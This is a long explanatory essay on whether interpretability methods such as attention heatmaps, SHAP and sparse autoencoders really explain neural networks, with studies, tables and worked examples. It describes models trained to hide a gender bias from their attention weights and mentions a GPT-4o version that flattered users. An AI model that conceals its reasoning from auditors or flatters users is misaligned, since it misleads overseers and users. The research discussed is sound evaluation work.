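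Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the yes-or-no datasets. The simplest was to train the same model with all attention weights equal. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. On the two news datasets, the model with equal weights scored almost as well as the one with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Shuffling weights that a model doesn't need will have little effect, so they dropped these two datasets as poor test cases.

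They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting weights to see how much attention varies from this change alone. Attention was surprisingly stable on SST but varied a good deal on discharge notes from patients without diabetes. Finding very different attention weights for one of those notes is therefore less remarkable than it looks.

The third test used the recurrent model's attention weights in a much simpler model, which scores each word independently of its neighbours and then uses the weights to average the scores. If attention were arbitrary, the weights would not help the simpler model.

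For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete rival model for each dataset. Its loss was

TVD(ŷ_rival, ŷ_original) − λ KL(α_rival ‖ α_original)

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how hard training pushes the weights apart. The rival has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts, which is far harder than adjusting each text's weights by hand.

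These are the F1 scores on the four datasets they kept:

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
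| Simple, weights from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, on every dataset. The rival's weights were usually a poor guide: on SST and IMDB they did worse than equal weights, and on Diabetes they did better than equal weights but far worse than the original ones. (Wiegreffe and Pinter put the exception, Anemia, down to its many positive cases and the few telltale words in them, which left the rival's weights closer to the original ones.)

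On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a rival model whose attention weights differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average (the maximum possible is 0.69), with no real loss of accuracy. On IMDB, they could increase the difference to 0.615 and still get an F1 of 0.905, but on Diabetes a similar increase cut F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how freely attention can vary, but also that anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" should pause.

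### How far each side was right

Jain and Wallace were right that a high attention weight on a word in a recurrent text classifier is not good evidence that the word caused the prediction. The rival models are stronger evidence of this than the original experiment, because they show that two networks can make nearly the same predictions on the same reviews while their attention heatmaps have little in common.

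The title of Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" claims too much. They tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on tasks where averaging all the words works nearly as well as attention, and in their simple encoder the weights agreed fairly well with gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right to ask for a baseline and a measure of how much the weights ordinarily vary before treating a result as strong evidence against attention. They also showed that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary.

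Their evidence in favour of attention is weaker than it first appears. If the weights help another model, they pick out words that predict the label, but the test can't show whether the recurrent model relied on those words. The rival's weights were also a poor guide partly because its training pushed them away from the original weights, and therefore away from the useful words. The results are still rather awkward for heatmaps, since the rival kept its accuracy while attending to positions whose own words are uninformative, presumably because the encoder had carried the information there.

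Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, other explanations don't count against it, and researchers should ask people to judge it. But most people who use a heatmap to debug a model or check it for bias need it to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its output.

### Bias that the weights don't show

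Pruthi and colleagues tested whether attention could be used to find bias. Their model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies, and they cut the numbers of female surgeons and male non-surgeons so that gender was a useful clue. Their recurrent model was right 96.4% of the time and gave about half of its attention to words that indicate gender. When those words were removed, such a model was right 93.3% of the time. They then trained a version that gave the gender words less than 0.1% of its attention and was still right 96.4% of the time.

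Three graduate students then judged whether gender had influenced the prediction in 50 highlighted biographies from each version. They answered yes for 66% of the examples from the ordinary model and for none from the altered one. They also rated the altered model's highlights as nearly as trustworthy, at 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary model's. Three people is a very small sample, but the students could hardly have done better, because the altered model's highlights didn't contain the information they needed.

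Pruthi and colleagues also examined how such models keep using words they barely attend to. In a task of identifying gender from pronouns, they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The recurrent model was still right over 99% of the time because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of a model with no encoder fell to about 50%, which is chance. That model had compensated for the small weights by making the pronouns' vectors larger. This works because a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

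Altering the models sometimes reduced their accuracy. On the task of judging a film review with an unrelated sentence attached, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. Because the researchers trained the models to hide a bias, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training does so. But it does mean that a regulator can't rely on attention weights from a company with something to hide.

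### The choice of task, and the case for saliency

By 2020 several researchers suspected that the debate had concentrated on the wrong tasks. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) report an argument by Vashishth and colleagues that attention matters much less when a model reads a single text than when it relates two, as in translation. The results of Pruthi and colleagues' English–German experiment fit this argument. Learned attention gave a BLEU score of 24.4, equal weights 18.5, and no attention 14.9. Moving attention almost entirely off the matching source words lowered the score to 20.6, though a milder shift lowered it very little.

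*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, reports failed attempts to train adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's to produce different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference. This suggests that the most striking result of 2019 depends on the task, although such weights may exist that the search didn't find.

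Bastings and Filippova argued that most participants in the debate wanted to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and that they had overlooked saliency methods, which are designed to answer that question. A gradient takes into account the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Computing a gradient takes one line of code. Researchers were already using gradients to evaluate attention, so they could have used the gradients as explanations instead. Even in translation, where attention heatmaps began, Ding and colleagues had found that saliency methods aligned words with their translations better than attention did.

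The case against attention is more persuasive than the case for saliency methods as the alternative. Bastings and Filippova themselves list known failures of saliency methods and do not recommend a particular one. *Order in the Court* (2021), a paper on how explanation methods disagree with one another, includes attention in its comparison without defending it. If the reference methods disagree, attention's correlation with any one of them, whether low or high, is weak evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

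Other researchers tried to repair attention instead. Mohankumar and colleagues noticed that the vectors of a recurrent encoder are often very similar to each other, in which case the weights make no difference. They trained the encoder to make the vectors less similar, and erasing highly weighted words then changed the model's answer more easily. By May 2022 the literature was large enough that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues published an introduction for newcomers, *Is Attention Explanation?*

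### Attention in transformers

Most of the models in the 2019 dispute had only one or two attention layers. Transformers, the networks behind BERT and nearly all current language models, have attention in every layer, in several parallel copies called heads. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 grids of weights for each sentence. A researcher who looks through all of them will probably find some that resemble grammatical relations.

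One way to reduce the grids to a single map is attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as one of two standard methods for transformers. It multiplies the grids of successive layers:

Ã = Πₗ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

Here A⁽ˡ⁾ is the grid for layer l, and the identity matrix I represents the skip connection around the attention step. Rollout tracks how positions mix over many layers, which a single grid can't show. But it uses only the weights, so, like a heatmap, it would understate the influence of a position with a small weight and a very large vector. The other method extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers and passes the output score back through the other parts of the network as well as attention.

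In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to use the older approach to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They planned to look for attention heads that link the two words. This only makes sense if the vector at the position of "Labradoodle" still represents that word several layers up. When they traced the vectors through the network, each quickly became a mixture of several positions, and by the middle layers it no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the word's original vector. They also shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, but the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured.

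The second finding is more worrying because it is the text equivalent of a saliency map that survives randomization. But the paper gives no figures for either finding, and "looked structured" is the kind of judgment by eye that it warns against. A vector can also turn away from its starting direction and still encode its word in some other form, which a probe could have checked. The attention part of this post-mortem is best taken as a credible warning from people who tried the method.

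Abdelhalim and colleagues trained small models to predict a word's properties, as listed by people in psychological studies, from BERT's input vector for the word. With one list, the score was 0.25. A model that predicted the list from itself reached only 0.27, so even a good score on this scale is low. Replacing the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might no longer be an animal, lowered the score only to 0.23. The researchers conclude that the method responds more to the list's statistical structure than to meaning, but that test left the other properties unchanged. When they shuffled all the properties, the score fell to 0.10, which they describe as nearly the same as the original, although it is well below it. As with the control tasks for probes, the useful figure is the gap between real and shuffled data, which here is 0.15.

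*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a more precise example of attention failing to explain behaviour. It studies why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the hardest cases, the attention weights were nearly the same whether the model succeeded or failed. The forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.6% both times. These figures don't support the explanation that models fail because they give too much attention to the forbidden word and too little to "Do not".

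### What attention weights can support

An attention weight is the exact weight a head gives to the vector at one position when it averages vectors across positions. If a head gives position 5 a weight of 0.7, the vector there gets 70% of the total weight. Treating this as the importance of the word at position 5 requires assuming that the vector still mainly represents that word and that the weight is a good measure of the vector's effect.

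The second assumption can fail even in the simplest model, with one attention layer and no encoder. Suppose that three words have weights αₜ of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and scores sₜ of 0.1, 5 and 0.1. Their contributions to the total are 0.07, 0.5 and 0.02. The word with the smallest weight accounts for about 85% of the total, but a heatmap of the weights would leave it almost blank. In such a model, the products αₜsₜ are a faithful explanation of the total and are as easy to compute as the weights.

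For larger models, a claim that a word or sentence mattered needs an experiment. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws are relevant to a court case and still offers attention over sentences as an explanation, but it also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predictions change. This is a reasonable test if it also removes random sentences for comparison, since Serrano and Smith found that ranking by attention usually does better than chance but often worse than other rankings. Some later authors are less careful. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation of a model's inner workings. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued for something like this, but Bastings and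 Filippova do not share that view.

Attention maps are still a reasonable source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats them this way, with researchers then testing the hypotheses by changing the attention heads themselves. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies this approach to language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16 to 24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed to move the attention.

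## Why untested explanations spread and keep being cited

Experiments with people have measured a few of the reasons untested explanations spread. Other proposed reasons, mostly about how researchers choose projects and write papers, are based on the judgment of people in the field.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding higher before trying to explain than afterwards. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for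 film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People often think they understand how something works better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four suggested causes, and two of them fit neural networks well. One is that people who can name a system's parts often assume they know how the whole system works. A label like "cat neuron" gives them little more than the name of a part. The other is that people find it hard to tell what a complete explanation of a complex system would look like.

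Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people using SHAP, the method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Participants played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default, and the SHAP scores appeared as shading on the applicant's details. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

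| Point in the study | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After guessing the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many guesses were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their rating. The moderated group had correctly answered an average of 2.85 out of eight questions about the model's outputs, and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The online group finished less confident than before seeing any explanation.

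Much of the drop came after people saw their results, and anyone who learns they got five of eight questions wrong will probably lower their rating. The study also had no group that took the test without SHAP scores, so it can't show that the scores caused the overconfidence. But it is good evidence that people's own sense of understanding, which many evaluations had relied on, is a poor way to judge an explanation.

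### Irrelevant detail and satisfying explanations

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of their examples, which concerns why people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one, that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, only restates the finding. Some participants saw versions with an extra sentence that explained nothing further but attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits that brain scans had linked to self-knowledge.

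All of Weisberg's groups preferred the good explanations. But the 81 novices and the 22 students in a neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they included the extra neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the extra neuroscience.

The effect seems real but small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect in laypeople. In their own online experiment with 430 people, the neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In their classroom data from 2008 to 2022, 887 students each rated one version of the example above on a scale from −2 to 2. There, the good explanation scored lower with the neuroscience, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.83 without it.

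Weisberg and colleagues tested sentences, although their experiments are often cited as evidence that pictures mislead people. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* reviews the studies behind the claim that brain images are unusually persuasive and finds little support for it. Brain images may persuade people simply because they contain information, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people believed saliency maps just because they were pictures.

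Other findings may fit the history of saliency maps better. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and rated the same study poorly when it didn't. A heatmap that outlines the bird in a photograph agrees with what nearly everyone already believes about recognising birds. Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue that gradient methods emphasize edges, which naturally catch people's attention, so the maps will tend to look right whether or not they reflect the model. None of these studies tested this explanation on heatmaps, so it remains a plausible guess.

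### Data scientists and their tools

Training in machine learning helps less than one might hope. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people at a large technology company use an interpretability tool on a model that predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted several common problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input, so a user can plot each input's effect.

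On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One of the others noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant was using the additive model, whose curves show exactly what the model does. The chart was accurate, but the participant wrongly took it as a reason to accept the strange pattern.

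Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them false charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they were no more likely to mention suspicions and rated the model as equally ready to deploy. About two thirds of all participants rated the model highly for deployment. More experienced participants were less likely to accept the false charts.

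Participants trusted the tools partly because they were popular. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but noted that the tool was popular. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that the illusion of explanatory depth could grow when people believe a source knows more than it does.

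Popularity also seems to affect which methods people choose. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. When asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity and 29.4% cited rigorous research backing. Nearly a quarter (23.5%) either had not checked whether the explanation was faithful or had assumed that it was. The sample is small, but the answers suggest one way a weak method can spread. Someone publishes convenient code, others use it because it is convenient, and later users adopt it because it is popular.

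### Vague aims and no agreed score

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that papers used the word "interpretable" for different properties and often called a model interpretable without giving an argument. Someone might want an explanation to decide whether to trust a model, to learn about causes in the world, or to check that a decision was fair. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. If a paper doesn't specify the purpose, it is hard to design an experiment that the explanation could fail.

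Lipton's argument came from reading papers, but Moshkovitz and colleagues later estimated how common the problem was. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explaining models, from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what their explanations should achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the figures are approximate. A paper can also have a clear aim without a formal definition, but researchers still had more reason to invent methods than to define what those methods should achieve.

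In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos identified five problems, chiefly a lack of specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They also blamed appealing visualizations, unverified methods, and a lack of both measurement and controlled experiments with users. Without measurement, they argued, researchers looking through pictures can easily pick the ones that fit their explanation, even unintentionally. Their case studies of saliency maps and single neurons show that these problems occurred, but not how much each contributed.

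They also point out that intuition works badly in spaces with many dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a bell curve's mass lies in a thin shell far from the centre, rather than near the middle as people expect. The noise-detecting neuron described earlier is an example of intuition failing.

In most of machine learning, standard tests catch many bad ideas. If a new way of training image classifiers doesn't work, low accuracy on a test will usually show this within days. Interpretability has no agreed test of whether someone has understood a network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording showed how easily analysis can go wrong without one by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip whose design is fully known. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that only one video game,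 such as Donkey Kong, needed in order to start. A researcher who didn't know the design might conclude that one of these was a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the transistors carried out basic operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need.

### The explanation of batch normalization

A good score can show that a technique works while leaving the explanation for its success untested. The best-known case is batch normalization, a technique for training networks faster, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015. Training programs process examples in small batches. For each neuron, batch normalization takes the values x₁, …, x_m over a batch of m examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

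yᵢ = γ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance over the batch and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, so the output can still have a different scale and centre.

Suppose that γ is 1, β is 0 and a neuron has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so the outputs are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If changes in earlier layers then raise all four values by 100, the outputs stay the same.

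As training changes the early layers of a network, the later layers receive inputs with a changing distribution and have to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it. The technique worked extremely well, with one image classifier reaching its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Many other researchers adopted the explanation along with the technique.

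In December 2017, Ali Rahimi criticized this habit at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in a speech accepting an award he shared with Ben Recht for an older paper. He compared machine learning to alchemy, which produced real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking alongside false theories. Batch normalization was one of his examples. He wanted a clear definition of internal covariate shift, evidence that batch normalization reduced it, and a reason why reducing it would speed up training. He did not object to using a technique that nobody fully understood.

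Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions have usually come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers who insist on theory may abandon methods that work, as he believed they had done with neural networks for more than a decade. His argument is a good defence of using batch normalization, but a much weaker defence of repeating an untested explanation of why it works.

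Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested that explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added right after each normalization layer. They changed the noise's distribution at every training step, which brought back the shifting inputs that batch normalization was supposed to remove. If the explanation were right, the noise should have removed most of the benefit. The noisy network's inputs were less stable than those of the network without batch normalization, yet it trained faster than that network and almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization.

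Since Ioffe and Szegedy had never defined internal covariate shift precisely, a defender could say that the noise test used the wrong definition. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried another definition, closer to the idea that layers have to adapt to each other. They measured how much the gradient for one layer changes when the earlier layers are updated. Networks with batch normalization often had at least as much of this shift as networks without it.

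They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step. They supported this with measurements and mathematics, but smoothness may not be the whole explanation either. *PyHessian* (2019) reports that batch normalization doesn't always make the loss smoother, especially in shallow networks. Engineers kept using batch normalization throughout, because its effect on training didn't depend on the explanation.

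In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt objected that papers often present speculation as established explanation. They used the same case as an example, citing a later paper that described internal covariate shift as a well-known problem. They recommended keeping speculation but labeling it clearly. As likely causes, they suggested the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for attracting attention. These causes are plausible, but the paper's examples don't measure them.

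### Citations after a failed test

The best data on whether discredited findings stay in use come from social science, where teams have systematically repeated published experiments. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers from three of these replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate received almost 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. The gap did not change significantly after the failures were published, and only 12% of the later citations they examined mentioned the failure.

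Experts who bet on which results would hold up before the replications predicted the outcomes well, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason weak papers get published. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, and that interesting papers then attract more citations, but they say their data can't establish this.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) report more hopeful results in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after each failed to replicate. A failed replication was associated with a drop from about 24 citations a year to about 21, or 14%, and the effect grew over time. Their sample of failed papers was much larger than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's, so their evidence of a decline is probably more reliable. The two studies also made different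 comparisons, and a popular paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than a sound but less exciting one.

Both studies are observational, and neither covers machine learning. Citation counts for the saliency and attention papers would also be hard to interpret, because anyone who writes about the dispute has to cite both sides. Figures on use are a little more informative. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, 24 of whom had used feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps and SHAP. But some methods in this family passed some of the tests, while others failed them.

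Refuting an idea also takes time that researchers could spend on other work. The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes a talk in which a theorist, Luxburg, began with a strong feeling that guaranteed explanations of AI systems were impossible, then spent half an hour on the details of one paper. The blogger sympathized, having found that a researcher who stops believing in a line of research can need another year to explain what is wrong with it. Many researchers presumably move on instead, so newcomers find the original papers but no published criticism.

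### New names and commercial incentives

Researchers can also overlook earlier criticism when a field changes its name. The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on what individual neurons compute and wanted to distinguish it from approaches such as saliency maps. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe show that the term now has several meanings. Some people use it only for research that identifies causal mechanisms, others for any study of a model's internals, and others for the work of a community with close ties to AI safety. The paper also describes a divide between this community and the language researchers who had already been studying model internals for years.

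Some critics argue that the new name made it easier to overlook the older field's failures, and so to repeat them. This is hard to prove. The change of name partly reflects a real change in method, since much of the newer research relies on interventions, which address one of the main weaknesses of saliency maps. But a researcher who reads only the newer literature could easily miss the control tasks for probes or the dispute over attention.

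Commercial incentives could work in a similar way. In the 2026 survey, 58.8% of respondents wanted their explanations to increase trust. The bail experiment showed that misleading explanations can do this too. A company that sells a model gains from customers' trust whether or not it is justified. A company that sells interpretability gains from the belief that its methods work. One such company, Goodfire, was involved in a dispute about readable neurons in late 2026. Only 8.8% of respondents mentioned complying with regulations, so legal pressure was not a common motive, at least in this small group. These figures don't show that commercial pressure has made published explanations worse.

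### The case for early intuitions

An incomplete explanation is not necessarily a mistake. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists avoid fooling themselves by treating explanations as provisional and trying to refute them. Even a wrong intuition can lead to a useful method, as it probably did with batch normalization.

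In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist and AI researcher Christopher Potts (2025) argues that sceptics of the field overlook how often analysis has improved models. For example, researchers found induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. This discovery helped other researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. Potts adds that several areas of AI, including neural networks, looked like dead ends before they became central, so he is reluctant to dismiss any area outright.

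His earliest example shows that a method can explain a network's decisions poorly and still be useful for something narrower. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their DeconvNet to look inside AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time. They noticed that its first layers missed some patterns and distorted others, so they made the first filters smaller and moved them in smaller steps, and accuracy improved. Sixt and colleagues later tested DeconvNet and found that its maps lose information about a network's later layers. But Zeiler and Fergus had used it to find a problem in the early layers, and they confirmed the problem by fixing it.

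Potts's argument is weaker where he counts almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability. With a definition that broad, it would be surprising if interpretability had not contributed to progress, but that contribution is little evidence that particular methods, such as heatmaps, are useful. In the 2026 survey, 76.5% of practitioners said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and Kaur and colleagues found that users can be enthusiastic about tools they misread.

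Moshkovitz and colleagues also doubt that LeCun's point about inventions preceding theory applies here. Deep learning could advance without a theory because accuracy kept improving on shared tests, and they see no comparable sign of progress in explaining models.

Potts concedes the most on safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story in which interpretability had made an AI system safer. His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its internals. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on extensive attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

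## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2020–2026

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single label for any of them is misleading. Around 2020, researchers proposed that networks still represent individual concepts, but spread them over overlapping groups of neurons. They later tried to separate the concepts with a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which became one of the most popular tools in interpretability. SAEs found many features that people could recognise. But when researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks in 2025, the simpler methods usually performed better.

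### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They proposed that networks consist of features, which are meaningful directions in the activations, and that the weights between features form circuits that a person can read as small algorithms. They called these claims speculative, but had tested some of their examples unusually well. They had seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves, including the neurons' responses to synthetic curves drawn at many angles and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

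Other neurons, called polysemantic, responded to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

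The same article described a circuit that might explain why such neurons exist. One layer had a neuron that detected cars from their windows and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal went to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was saving space, since few pictures show both a car and a dog and later layers could usually distinguish the two. They called this superposition. It was a single example, and Cammarata, one of its discoverers, concluded in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they had misread it.

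*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Researchers can observe polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, whereas superposition is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition, because the layer stores only two features and their directions are perpendicular. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

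### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce superposition. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When the features were often active, the networks stored only the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were usually zero. The directions for these features were not all perpendicular, so the features interfered somewhat with each other.

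A small example shows why this works. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With b set to zero, the network recovers these values:

| Active features | Stored as h | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
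| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference. It reconstructs two active features at half strength, and three cancel out. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in 13.5% of cases and two or more in only 0.7%, so saving space this way rarely causes errors. The first coordinate alone would look like a neuron that reacts to all three features.

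A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so superposition could save many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proved that superposition can happen in toy networks, but they chose the features themselves, made them sparse, and gave the networks too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, and how much superposition real models contain remains an open question.

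### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model does store features as overlapping directions, it may be possible to recover them from its activations. An SAE takes the activations x at one place in a model and rewrites them using a much longer list of features f, most of them zero. The first line below is the encoder and the second is the decoder:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in f is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the loss

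‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a charge on activity, with λ setting the price. (The columns have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the charge by making the activations tiny and the columns long.)

In the example with three directions, suppose x is (−0.5, 0.87). The feature values (0, 1, 0) reconstruct it exactly. The values (1, 2, 1) do too, because the three directions sum to zero, so adding 1 to each value doesn't change the reconstruction. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second, so training moves toward the first, which has only one active feature.

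The sparsity penalty also has side effects. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tried to reduce them in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. One side effect is that activations come out too small. If the true value is 1, the SAE minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the activation and λ is the strength of the penalty. The best f is then 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Another design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

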